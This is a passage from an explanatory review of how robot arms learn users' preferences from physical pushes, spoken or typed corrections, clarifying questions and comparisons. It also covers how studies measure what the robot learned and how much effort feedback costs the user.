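The arm also pulls gently towards its planned path, so the user can feel where it is heading. Losey and colleagues kept this resistance because without it people could not easily tell whether they needed to push again.

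### Updating one feature at a time

It is hard to push a seven-jointed arm so that only one feature of its motion changes. Losey and colleagues' remedy, first published in 2018, is to have the robot update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the example tabulated above, that feature is closeness to the table, so the robot raises its weight to 0.50 and leaves the other two at 1.00 and 0.80. The designer has to scale the features sensibly so that the robot can compare a change in height with a change in tilt.

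In simulation, the rule helped when the user made mistakes. A simulated user who tended to accidentally pull the cup towards their body had to correct the robot at 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every feature. When the simulated user made no mistakes, the two methods performed identically.

Twelve people then tried both methods on the real arm. In one task, the robot carried the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

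| What the robot learned | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights overall | No significant difference | One at a time better |
| Height of the cup | All at once better | One at a time better |
| Tilt of the cup | One at a time better | One at a time better |

Whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot updated only the tilt and learned nothing about height. This may explain the poor result for height in the simpler task.

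In both tasks, updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. But the force and duration of their pushes did not drop significantly, and they did not feel more successful as teachers.

Updating only one feature at a time also discards information when the user means two things at once. Suppose the user moves the cup down and away from the laptop, which raises closeness to the table by 0.30 and distance from the laptop by 0.20. A robot that updates every feature learns both wishes, while one that updates a single feature learns only about height. The robot chooses which feature to update at every time step, so the user can correct the other feature a moment later. But if height changes more throughout the push, the robot never learns about the laptop.

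The user therefore has to express the two wishes in separate movements. Participants seem to have managed this, since the method did best when both features were wrong. However, the researchers had told them which method the robot was using, which a home user might not know. Another remedy is to let the user say what the push was for, as in QuickLAP, a method that combines a push with a sentence.

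### Pushes that belong together

Sometimes the user has to make one thing worse before everything can be corrected. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studied two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards the wrong container. The user could push only one arm at a time, so moving the first arm towards the right container squeezed or stretched the bag until the user moved the second arm to match. A robot that interpreted the first push in isolation would infer that the user did not mind the bag being squashed.

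Their method scores the whole series of pushes under each candidate set of weights. It adds up the rewards of the paths that the pushes produced, counting recent paths more, and subtracts the user's effort. It then compares this score with the best score possible under those weights with the same number of pushes. The closer the two scores are, the more probable the weights. If the user cares about the bag, a small squeeze followed by a repair is about the best they can do, so the robot does not take the squeeze as a sign that the user wants the bag squeezed.

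Nine people each gave five series of corrections, and the robot had to identify which of three sets of weights matched the person's assigned goal. It was right 82% of the time when it used the whole series, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated each push separately, which is no better than the 33% expected from random guessing.

In a separate online simulation with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the whole series when there was only one robot. A single arm carrying coffee may therefore gain little from a method that uses the whole series, provided the user can fix the entire path. That method also has to calculate the best pushes for each candidate in advance, which is manageable for three candidates but harder when the weights can take many values. However, a robot that looks only at the final path cannot learn until the task is over.

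### Pushes that fit no known feature

Updating one feature at a time does not help if the robot has no feature for what the user is correcting. Bobu and colleagues' method estimates β from wasted effort, so the robot learns less from such a push.

If the robot calculates a 20% probability that a known feature explains the push, it makes 20% of the usual update. A change of 0.30 in closeness to the table then raises the weight from 0.20 to 0.26 instead of 0.50. Because people often change several features by accident, the robot estimates β separately for each feature.

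Bobu and colleagues calibrated the method on single pushes from 12 people. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was trying to change.

The robot must then decide how to respond to a push it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working near someone who corrects it only occasionally could ignore the push, while a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask what they meant. Ignoring the push avoids an interruption, but the user may push again. Asking takes the user's time but could reveal the missing feature.

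### How the robot's behaviour affects corrections

Methods that learn from corrections generally assume that people push the robot when it is about to make a mistake and otherwise leave it alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script.

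Left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. Its motion was either predictable (taking an efficient path), legible (exaggerating the path to reveal the target early), or illegible (heading towards the wrong target first). Ten people saw each combination of skill and motion.

| | Skilled robot | Unskilled robot |
|---|---|---|
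| Impending failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Good attempts that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, legible motion | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, predictable motion | 14.2% | 4.6% |

All four differences were significant and opposite to the researchers' prediction that people would trust a skilled robot and let it continue for longer. The researchers now suggest that people expect more from a skilled robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an unskilled one the benefit of the doubt. Legible motion did not significantly improve people's ability to tell whether the robot would fail.

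However, the published figures are inconsistent. The unskilled robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those failures and corrected 2.0% of the good attempts, about 26% of the attempts they left alone would have been failures, but the paper gives 4.1%. For the skilled robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the paper gives 7.1%. If the two robots' labels were swapped, the calculation would give about 4% and 9%, much closer to the published figures, and the results would support the original predictions about missed and unnecessary corrections. The direction of the effect is therefore doubtful until someone checks the data.

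Either way, what it means when the user does not push would depend on the robot's skill and could change as the robot improves. A robot that always treats the absence of a push as approval could misread its user.

Wang and colleagues also tested the assumption that people trade effort against precision. Corrections that took more effort tended to be more precise, but the link was weak. For the robot labelled unskilled, it was significantly weaker with legible motion than with predictable motion. Their measure of effort adds up force over time, so a slow, careful correction can count as more effort than a short shove, and a robot should not assume that a forceful push is accurate.

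### Hand, joystick or gesture

A user can move the arm without touching it. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared guiding the arm by hand with using a joystick and with making hand gestures in front of a sensor. Eight people recorded 168 demonstrations of three tasks: putting a peg in a bowl, touching a measurement point with a probe and wrapping a cable. The robot then replayed each recording, usually at least three times.

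| | By hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful replays, peg | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Successful replays, probe | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Successful replays, cable | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| Average demonstration, peg | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Average demonstration, probe | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 41.6 s |
| Average demonstration, cable | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |

Guiding by hand was fastest in every task, and all participants called it the easiest method. On a modified NASA-TLX scale from 1 to 7, its mental demand averaged 1.71, compared with 3.86 for the joystick and 3.71 for gestures. The joystick required the least physical effort. Two participants preferred gestures overall, even though the sensor sometimes lost track of their hands. Because there were so few participants, the researchers treat the questionnaire results as exploratory.

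The joystick did best with the peg, which mostly required moving the gripper without turning it. It was much slower when people had to both move and rotate the gripper, because they had to do each separately and think about which button to press. The best device depended on the task as well as the user.

These were complete demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to corrections. The joystick's slowness would matter less for a brief adjustment. Its separate controls might help, because a user could lower the cup without tilting it, which is difficult with a hand on the arm. The robot would have fewer accidental changes to interpret, but the user would have to find the right control while the robot was already moving the coffee.

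## Telling the robot in words

When a user presses the robot's arm down and it also slides towards the laptop, the robot has to guess which change the user wanted. The user could make this clear by saying "carry it lower". In words, a user can also give the reason for a complaint, while a push shows only a different path and a choice between two motions shows only which one the user liked better overall. Users can even mention something the robot does not measure, such as steam from the cup fogging up their glasses.

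A user who names the reason for a complaint can tell the robot more than one who only chooses between two motions. As a rough estimate, if the robot tracks eight features and the user might find any of them too high or too low, there are 16 possible complaints, and identifying one takes 4 bits of information. A choice between two motions provides at most 1 bit, so the robot would need at least four error-free answers to learn what the user can say in three words. To use those words, the robot has to connect them to its reward function. Researchers have treated a sentence as a direction in which to change the motion, as an instruction to edit the robot's list of features, and as an explanation of why the user pushed the robot.

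### Sentences as directions

People often correct a robot by comparing what it did with what they want, as in "move faster" or "stay further from the laptop". *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) represents each motion as a point in a space of learned features and each sentence as an arrow in the same space. Adding the arrow to the point gives a new point, which represents the original motion improved in the way the user asked.

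The robot learns these arrows before it meets any user. Its training data consists of pairs of recorded motions, each with a sentence that describes how the second motion differs from the first. The sentence need not express anyone's preference, so "move faster" is the right label whenever the second motion is faster, even if everybody would like the slower one better. Training adjusts the points and arrows so that the following quantity is positive for as many pairs as possible:

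arrow for the sentence · (point for the second motion − point for the first motion)

On motions and sentences held back from training, the arrow pointed the right way for 85% of the pairs in one simulation and 83% in another.

When a user comments on a motion, the robot infers that the user prefers the improved motion to the one they saw. It also infers that they prefer this improvement to the others they could have asked for, which is how Jeon and colleagues interpreted instructions.

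Both conclusions are comparisons, so the choice model applies to them. In the earlier example, a hurried user has weights (3, 1) on speed and distance from the laptop, a cautious user has weights (1, 3), and β is 1. The sentence "stay further from the laptop" is an arrow of (0, 1), which is worth 3 to the cautious user and 1 to the hurried one. The cautious user would prefer the improved motion with probability 0.95 and the hurried user with probability 0.73, so the first conclusion raises the robot's belief that the user is cautious only from 0.50 to 0.57. If the user could have said "move faster" instead, a cautious user would choose the sentence about distance with probability 0.88 and a hurried one with probability 0.12. Together, the two conclusions raise the belief to 0.91, so most of the information comes from the user's choice of what to complain about.

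Yang and colleagues train a neural network on these comparisons instead of applying Bayes' rule. In simulation, the network learned better from both comparisons than from either one alone. They also tried a simpler method that has no reward function and switches to the stored motion most nearly in the arrow's direction. The motions improved but did not reach the best one, because the method doesn't keep track of earlier sentences and can alternate between two fairly good motions.

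### Comments compared with choices

Ten people then taught a real WidowX arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on a stove. They gave feedback 20 times by watching a motion and typing a comment, and 20 times by watching two motions and choosing the better one. Afterwards they ticked the qualities they found satisfactory in each method.

| | Typed comments | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
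| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Commenting took 11.3% less time than choosing, including the typing. Users who commented watched half as many motions, so thinking and typing must have taken up much of the time this saved. Commenting times also varied more, depending on the motion. This may be why more people found choosing convenient even though it was slower.

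After every five answers, users rated the best motion the robot had found so far. Over the whole session, these ratings were significantly higher with comments, and scores in the final survey were 23.9% higher on average. But the robot picked the motions at random for both methods, and random pairs are a weak baseline. The robot could also interpret only comments about things that appeared in its recordings, so it could not have reliably interpreted a remark about a laptop.

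Choosing which motion to show the user can also help the robot learn from comments. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) selects the motion with the highest information gain. In the coffee example, a motion that is both slow and close to the laptop would work well, because a hurried user would complain about the speed and a cautious one about the laptop. In simulation, the robot learned faster from these motions than from random ones. In a further study with ten people, selection raised users' scores by 8.31% on average, a modest gain from a small sample.

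### Letting a language model edit the features

A user may mention something that no feature on the robot's list describes. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents a method called FLEX, in which a language model edits the list each time the user types a correction. The robot then estimates the features' weights from demonstrations.

Suppose the robot is carrying coffee, and its list includes distance from a wooden bowl but nothing about the laptop. The user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX then makes three kinds of edit, using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

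1. **Add.** The model reads the task, a description of the objects on the table and any earlier corrections, and judges whether the current features can explain the sentence. They cannot, so it proposes distance from the laptop and writes a short program to calculate it.
2. **Generalise.** The model works out the intent behind the sentence, which is presumably to avoid damaging the laptop. It then looks for a wider group of objects that the same intent would cover. The description lists the laptop as "electronic", so the new feature becomes distance from electronics, which includes the user's phone.
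3. **Mask.** The model goes through the features one by one and judges whether the robot still needs each of them. The bowl has no bearing on the user's complaint, so the model removes it.

The order of the steps matters because a new feature has to be on the list before the model can generalise it, and masking comes last so that the model evaluates each feature in its final form.

The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in a simulated grid world. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible path and 1 the best, FLEX scored 0.99 when the list needed all three edits. A method that only removes features from a long initial list scored 0.83, and one that only adds features scored 0.69. Having GPT-4o rewrite the whole list at once scored 0.78, and only 0.64 in a case that just required adding one feature. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might need less step-by-step guidance.

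In separate tests of each step, FLEX's model made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If these errors are independent, about one in six of the user's sentences would lead to at least one wrong edit. The user can correct a mistake later, but only after noticing it.

The robot's behaviour can hide such a mistake. In one of the paper's scenarios, a phone lies so close to the laptop that a robot avoiding the laptop also avoids the phone. The user sees nothing wrong and types "Good, don't spill on my laptop." Once the laptop is gone, a robot that never generalised its feature may carry the coffee close to the phone. The user was right to praise the path but could not see the list behind it.

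### FLEX with twelve users

Twelve people tried three methods: FLEX, the one that only adds features, and the one that only removes them. With each method, they went through five stages of a task. They watched the robot's current motion and a goal motion, then typed a correction to bring the current motion closer to the goal. The tasks were to keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from things that burn, and a bowling ball away from fragile objects.

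Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than the adding method (p = 0.006) and the removing method (p = 0.031) on how well it understood what they wanted. They also rated it significantly higher than the adding method on task performance and on leaving the rest of the motion unchanged. FLEX had the highest average rating for ease of use, but the difference was not significant.

The ease-of-use scale had two items, on whether the robot needed few corrections and whether the user had to keep correcting it. Neither measured the effort of putting a complaint into words. A large difference in that effort was unlikely anyway, because everyone typed corrections with all three methods.

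The participants watched simulated motion because some rival methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' sentences with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward. However, no participant corrected a physical robot while it was moving. The researchers also assigned the preferences, so the study did not test whether people can put their own wishes into words.

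### Using words to explain a push

A user who is already holding the arm can speak while pushing it. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *QuickLAP*, use the words to work out which features the push was about. They call a language model twice. The first call marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant to what the user said. The second suggests how much each weight should change and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The robot then updates each weight separately:

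new θ = old θ + [σ² ÷ (Λσ² + 1)] × ΔΦ + [1 ÷ (Λσ² + 1)] × μ

Here ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight that the language model suggests. σ² is the model's uncertainty about μ, and it shrinks towards 0 as confidence approaches 1. Λ is the weight's resistance to change. It is moderate for relevant features and very large for irrelevant ones, so the weights of irrelevant features normally barely change.

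In the earlier example, a push raised closeness to the table by 0.30 but accidentally lowered distance from the laptop by 0.10. If the user says "carry it lower" at the same time, the first call should mark only closeness to the table as relevant. The weight on distance from the laptop then stays at 0.80, whereas the push alone would have lowered it to 0.70. Suppose the second call suggests raising the weight on closeness to the table, which starts at 0.20, by 0.80. With Λ = 1 and σ² = ((1 − confidence) ÷ confidence)², the result depends on the model's confidence:

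| Confidence | Multiplier on the push | Multiplier on the words | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

At low confidence, this is nearly the same as the ordinary rule for learning from a push, which gave 0.50. At high confidence, the words determine the size of the change. The user can also mention two features at once, such as "lower, and away from the laptop", and this suits a robot better than the rule that updates only the feature a push changed most.

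The user still has to push the robot as well as speak to it. In the researchers' implementation, the suggested change to a feature cannot exceed five times the change that the push made to it. If the user presses the cup straight down and says "lower, and keep it level", the robot learns nothing about tilt because the push did not alter it. Recording the speech, transcribing it and calling the language model twice also took roughly three to six seconds, by which time the coffee may already have passed the laptop.

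### Vague words with a clear push

An appendix to *QuickLAP* reports a simulated driving test of six phrases that all meant the car should avoid traffic cones. Steering corrections alone left an average error of 0.51 in the learned weights. Adding "Steer clear of the cone" reduced the error to 0.17, and even "Be careful" reduced it to 0.28. The vague phrase helped because the language model received information about which features the correction had changed. When the researchers withheld that information, the model could not reliably connect vague phrases to features, and the error was much higher.

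Compared with corrections alone, QuickLAP reduced error by over 70%, the figure in the abstract, only in the two simplest driving scenes. The reduction was 23% and 35% in the two busier scenes and 56% for a simulated robot arm.

Fifteen non-experts then taught the simulated car with a steering wheel and a microphone. Each used three methods, one that learned from the steering, one from the words, and one from both. In the words-only method, the language model still received information about what the steering had changed, but the update itself did not use the steering.

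| | Steering | Words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the user, seven-point scale | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Ease of use, seven-point scale | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Overall rank, from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |
| Error in what the car learned | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

When the robot used both speech and steering, the error was significantly lower and the rank significantly better than when it used either alone. Participants also felt significantly better understood than when it used only steering. Ease of use did not differ significantly between methods. The ease-of-use scale used the same two questions about the number of corrections as the FLEX study. Participants both spoke and steered under every method, so the study could not show whether speaking made their task harder.

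Words alone worked about as well as words and steering together in the simulations and in a pilot with 12 experts, but much worse with non-experts, who often said things like "move to the right lane", which matches none of the car's features. In those cases, QuickLAP relied more on the steering. Sometimes the words made up for a steering mistake, as when one participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle. Real users make mistakes in both, so it helps that the robot can rely on either.

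### How far is "away"?

"Stay away from the laptop" specifies the feature (distance from the laptop) and the direction (farther), but not the amount. The user might want a gap of 10 centimetres or half a metre, so each method has to get the amount from somewhere else.

| Method | What the words settle | What settles the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences as directions | Which way to change the motion | Repeated comments |
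| FLEX | Which features matter | Demonstrations |
| QuickLAP | Which features the push was about, and a suggested change | The push, if the words are vague |

Even when a user mentions an amount, the robot may not take it into account. Yang and colleagues' training keeps every arrow close to the same length, so the robot treats "a little further" and "much further" as requests for steps of about the same size. FLEX assumes that a sentence specifies only which features matter, so it ignores the amount in "Stay even further away from the laptop", as the paper acknowledges. With the laptop already on the list, the sentence would not make the robot keep a greater distance.

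People find it hard to give a robot feedback as a number. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this with a robot arm for bathing and other care, which may touch several parts of the body at once. Eleven people aged 21 to 28 sat in a wheelchair or lay on a bed while the robot pressed on their arm or abdomen. In some trials, they described the problem in words, such as "I feel slightly uncomfortable around my abdomen". In others, they stated how much the force should change in newtons.

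Ten of the 11 participants preferred describing it in words. They also rated descriptions significantly lower on mental demand, hurriedness and irritation, three scales adapted from the NASA-TLX. The test may have favoured words, because few people know how strong a newton feels. A slider, or buttons marked "softer" and "much softer", might have been just as easy. None of the participants had limited mobility, unlike many of the people the robot is meant to help.

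Descriptions are less precise than numbers. PrioriTouch converts each one into a body part and a small or large increase or decrease in force, so "My stomach hurts a bit" becomes a small decrease at the abdomen. These four options give at most 2 bits of information about the force, while a choice among 16 values in newtons could give 4. Madan and colleagues call the loss of precision a reasonable trade-off, but they did not measure how much it worsened the robot's estimate. The effect may be small in practice, since a precise number is informative only if the user knows which number they want. Someone in discomfort may know only that the pressure should drop a little, and can speak again if it is still too high.

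Speaking again interrupts the task. After a complaint, PrioriTouch withdraws the arm and rehearses different priorities in a simulation before it touches the person again. This took 52 seconds on average, falling to about 30 as the robot's estimates improved. An imprecise answer can therefore take more of the user's time than it saved if it leads to one more complaint.

### When the user's wish is unusual

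FLEX extends a user's remark about a laptop to a phone because the language model infers a likely reason for the remark, based on what people usually want. According to the paper, this works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

A user on a video call might type "Keep away from the laptop" because the arm is blocking the camera. The model would probably treat this as a concern about spills and extend the feature to all electronics. The robot would then take a needless detour around the phone, and might still pass behind the user in view of the camera. FLEX's user study could not have revealed this problem because it assigned preferences that almost anyone would share.

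Context can have the same effect in QuickLAP. When one participant said "coin" instead of "cone", the language model correctly interpreted the word as "cone" because the scene contained a cone and no coin. A robot that corrects unlikely requests this way could also change a strange request that the user meant. The user's push only partly protects against this, because if the model marks a feature as irrelevant, the robot barely changes that feature's weight, however firmly the user pushes.

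Yang and colleagues' method does not infer the user's reasons, so it can follow an odd request about a familiar feature, such as moving closer to the pan, as readily as a common one. But it has no basis for applying a remark about a laptop to a phone, so the user has to complain about each object separately. A robot that infers reasons saves most people from repeating themselves but works less well for people whose reasons are unusual.

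### Asking what the user meant

The robot can also reply with a question. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it could ask "Should I keep it away from your phone too?", which the user can answer in one word. If the robot gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the answer provides 0.47 bits of information on average. At 99%, it provides 0.08 bits. With the earlier threshold of 0.1 bits per question, the robot would ask at 90% but not at 99%.

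The weakness of this rule is that the probability comes from the same common-sense guess. The language model will assign the highest probabilities to preferences that nearly everyone shares, so the robot may never ask a user who doesn't share them. A designer could require the robot to ask whenever it applies a remark to a new kind of object, but most users would then spend time confirming obvious guesses.

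To ask useful questions, the robot also needs a record of what it is unsure about. FLEX keeps one list of features and QuickLAP one estimate of the weights, and neither asks the user questions. MAPLE (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) instead keeps a range of possible preferences. It uses a language model to estimate how likely each one is from the user's sentences and rankings of motions, and it selects questions that should reduce the remaining uncertainty. Madan and colleagues also suggest asking questions when vague early feedback slows learning, but they have not yet tested this.

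A robot can ask about a distance by demonstrating it. Suppose that after "stay away from the laptop", the gap the user wants is equally likely to be any of eight values from 5 to 40 centimetres, which leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. The robot could carry the cup past the laptop at 20 centimetres and ask whether that is far enough. A reliable yes or no would halve the possibilities, and two more such questions would identify the gap to within 5 centimetres. The user would not have to estimate a distance or put it into words, but would have to watch the robot pass the laptop three times.

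## How clarity and ease are measured, and which format does best

To compare watching the cup pass the laptop three times with typing a sentence or moving a slider, researchers have to measure both what the robot learned and how much effort the user spent answering. They can measure each in several ways, and which format does best can depend on the measure.

### Measuring what the robot learned

A robot calculates information gain from its own model of how the user makes choices, so the figure is only as reliable as that model. Researchers need an independent check to find out whether the robot has learned what the user wants.

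One check is to set aside some of the user's answers and count how many the robot predicts correctly. This works even when nobody knows the user's true weights, so users can teach their own preferences. But the score depends on how consistent the user is. If a user picks the motion that suits them better 88% of the time, a robot with perfect weights will still get 12% of the answers wrong. The score also depends on the questions, since almost any robot can predict the answer when one motion is plainly worse.

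If the researchers know the true weights, they can measure the distance between those and the robot's estimate. But the same distance can matter a lot or not at all. In the coffee example, the user prefers the detour only when their weight on speed is below about 0.55. The table shows three possible errors, with distances calculated from both weights.

| True weight on speed | Robot's estimate | Distance between weights | Path the robot takes | Reward lost |
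|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Detour (right) | 0 |
| 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.06 | Straight (wrong) | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.52 | Straight (wrong) | 0.38 |

The first estimate is far off but does no harm, at least while these are the only two paths. The second is close but leads to the wrong path, although this user hardly minds which path the robot takes. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both the distance and a conflict percentage, which is the share of the robot's actions that differ from the best actions under the true weights.

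Other studies measure the robot's behaviour by lost reward, task success or users' ratings of the final motion. Users' ratings are the closest to what matters in a home, but they can hide differences in learning, as they did in the slider study by Wilde and colleagues.

Researchers also count how many answers the robot needs to reach a given standard. This combines clarity and ease in one number, but it counts a button press and a ten-minute demonstration equally.

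### Measuring what an answer costs the user

The time a user takes to answer a question is easy to record, but a long response time may mean the question was hard, the video was long or the user was being careful.

Researchers use questionnaires to ask users directly about effort. Many studies shorten or adapt the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, so their scores are hard to compare. Vanc and colleagues, for example, left out time pressure and combined mental demand, physical demand, effort, frustration and dissatisfaction into one score. They also asked users which method felt easiest, which felt most precise and which they would use again, since one person may give three different answers.

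Some researchers ask users how confident they are in each answer. Confidence partly measures ease, because doubt is unpleasant, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. FARPLS made users more consistent without making them more confident.

A fourth method gives the user a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a light changes colour. Attention is limited, so a person who is thinking hard about the robot's question should react more slowly to the light. This avoids relying on people's own reports of their effort.

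Time and reported effort can favour different interfaces. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave around them. The choices concerned its speed, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. Each person watched recordings of the robot and used three methods:

- A questionnaire, in which they selected a level for each setting, took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
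- Comments in their own words, spoken or typed, took 6 minutes 16 seconds.
- Choosing between pairs of settings took the full 30 minutes allowed, by which time people had completed only about 41 of the 153 pairs.

Comments took one and a half times as long as the questionnaire, but participants rated them less mentally and physically demanding on average and thought they had performed better. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher with comments, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who had just finished the comparisons and was still exhausted.

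Comparisons did worst on every NASA-TLX scale, but this interface asked about every possible pair. At about 44 seconds each, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. The researchers argue that even well-chosen comparisons would demand too much of these users, but they did not test any. They turned only the comments into rules for the robot, so the study compares how much effort the three methods took but not how accurately each would have taught the robot.

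### What the usual measures leave out

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and grouped the measures they found into seven qualities of good feedback. The table paraphrases their definitions.

| Quality | Question | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Can users say what they mean? | See which format they choose when they have several |
| Ease | How much time and thought does an answer take? | Workload ratings and response times |
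| Definiteness | Does the system know how certain an answer is? | Check whether it records signs of doubt |
| Context independence | Would the user give the same answer in other circumstances? | Change the interface or the robot's skill |
| Precision | Does the user give the same answer twice? | Repeat a question |
| Unbiasedness | Are the user's errors random, or do they lean one way? | Compare answers with a known reference |
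| Informativeness | How much does the answer change the robot's model? | Measure the drop in uncertainty |

The usual measures cover how informative the feedback is and how easy it is to give. An error in the learned weights may also reflect poor precision or bias, but the size of the error doesn't show which. The distinction matters because asking more questions averages out random mistakes but doesn't correct a bias. For example, if a user always clicks the left-hand video and the interface repeats each pair in the same positions, measured precision will be perfect even though the answers contain no information about what the user wants. Swapping the videos when a pair is repeated would reveal the bias.

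Bias is hard to detect in a home because, as Metz and colleagues explain, if the user's feedback is the only evidence of what they want, there is nothing to compare it with. Context independence is also easy to overlook. The virtual-dog study showed how much ratings depend on earlier behaviour only because it compared dogs with different levels of skill.

The most serious omission from these measures is expressiveness, or whether a format lets users say what they want. Metz and colleagues imagine a user who tells a household robot to hang shirts without folding them. If the robot instead shows this user pairs of folded shirts and asks which is neater, it may get quick, consistent and informative answers. It could also predict further answers very well, but it would still fold the shirts because the comparisons gave the user no way to object to folding.

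Some of these qualities conflict. Metz and colleagues expect people to be more consistent when they have fewer options, but fewer options also limit what people can express. The researchers derived the seven qualities from the literature and did not measure how the formats score on each, so their expectation that comparisons are the most consistent format is a hypothesis.

### Four formats in two tasks

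Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared the ease of four formats using several measures. They recruited 150 online workers and kept the 144 who completed the study properly. Half taught a computer to land a spacecraft upright between two flags in a simple game, and the other half taught it to caption photographs with one word. Each person used all four formats.

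| Format | Landing | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating | Fly the spacecraft with the keyboard | Type a caption |
| Thumbs up or down | Judge one recorded landing | Judge one caption |
| Comparing | Pick the better of two recordings | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking | Select the best part of a recording with a slider | Select the parts of the photograph that best justify a caption |

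The researchers kept the screens and controls as similar as they could and varied the order of the formats. Participants answered five questions in each format and pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. They rated their confidence after each answer and the format after each set of five. At the end, they ranked the four formats.

| Measure | Landing | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Reported mental effort | Highest for marking; higher for comparing than for thumbs | Highest for marking |
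| Response time | Longest for marking; longer for comparing than for demonstrating or thumbs | Longest for marking |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstrating and thumbs than for comparing and marking | Highest for demonstrating, then thumbs |
| Reaction to the circle | Slower when demonstrating than with thumbs | Fastest when marking |
| Order of preference | Demonstrating, comparing, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, comparing, demonstrating, marking |

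The differences in the first four rows are statistically significant. In both tasks, people also found marking significantly more frustrating, more needlessly complex and harder to use than every other format. Demonstrating and giving a thumbs up or down did best overall. Comparing ranked between those two and marking on several measures, though it often did not differ significantly from those two.

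People found it easy to demonstrate a flight, although Koppol and colleagues had expected a format to become harder as the number of possible responses grew. With four possible actions at each step, a ten-step flight could go in more than a million ways. The researchers suggest that people take mental shortcuts and never consider most of the possible flights. If so, a robot that treats a demonstration as a choice from all possible trajectories is using the wrong choice set, which is the error that Freedman and colleagues studied.

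The study's results also did not support the common belief that comparing or marking must be easier than demonstrating because it requires fewer inputs. A user who marks the best part of a landing adjusts a slider only twice, but has to watch the whole recording, remember it and decide where that part starts and ends.

These results may not hold for corrections, which Koppol and colleagues did not test. The researchers group corrections with marking because in both the user responds to part of an attempt. But pushing a robot's arm may be much easier than marking a recording, since the user can act at the moment something goes wrong.

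Second, the computer didn't learn anything from the answers, so the study measured ease but not clarity. Marking could still be worth the extra effort. An attempt of ten steps contains 55 possible unbroken stretches, so marking one of them could provide up to 5.8 bits of information, while a thumb up or down provides at most 1 bit. But people may not mark stretches consistently enough to provide much of that information.

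### How one measure can reverse the ranking

Marking was the least demanding way to teach captions when judged only by reactions to the circle. Participants reported the opposite, and their response times were consistent with their reports. Koppol and colleagues note that earlier research found the same kind of disagreement. They attribute it to people spending longer on the hard questions, which gave them more opportunities to respond to the circle.

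In the landing task, people reacted more slowly when demonstrating than when using thumbs up or down, although they did not report significantly more effort. This may be because flying the spacecraft with the keyboard kept their fingers busy and required them to watch the screen constantly, which could delay another key press even if flying took little thought. A second task that uses the same hands and eyes as the first measures competition for them as well as mental effort.

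Participants did not always prefer the easiest format either, so preference alone is not a reliable measure of ease. In the landing task, they ranked comparing above giving a thumbs up or down, even though comparing took significantly longer, felt like more effort and left them less confident in their answers.

Preferences also changed with the task. Demonstrating ranked first for landings and third for captions. Koppol and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, because different people did the two tasks. The difference is still plausible, because flying is a game, while captioning 20 photographs is tedious.

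The finding about marking is fairly secure because response time, reported effort, frustration and preference all support it in both tasks. The gap between comparing and giving a thumbs up or down is much less secure. A study that relies on one measure of ease may pick up something specific to that measure, so researchers should at least record what people did and ask them how it felt.

### Watching someone else teach

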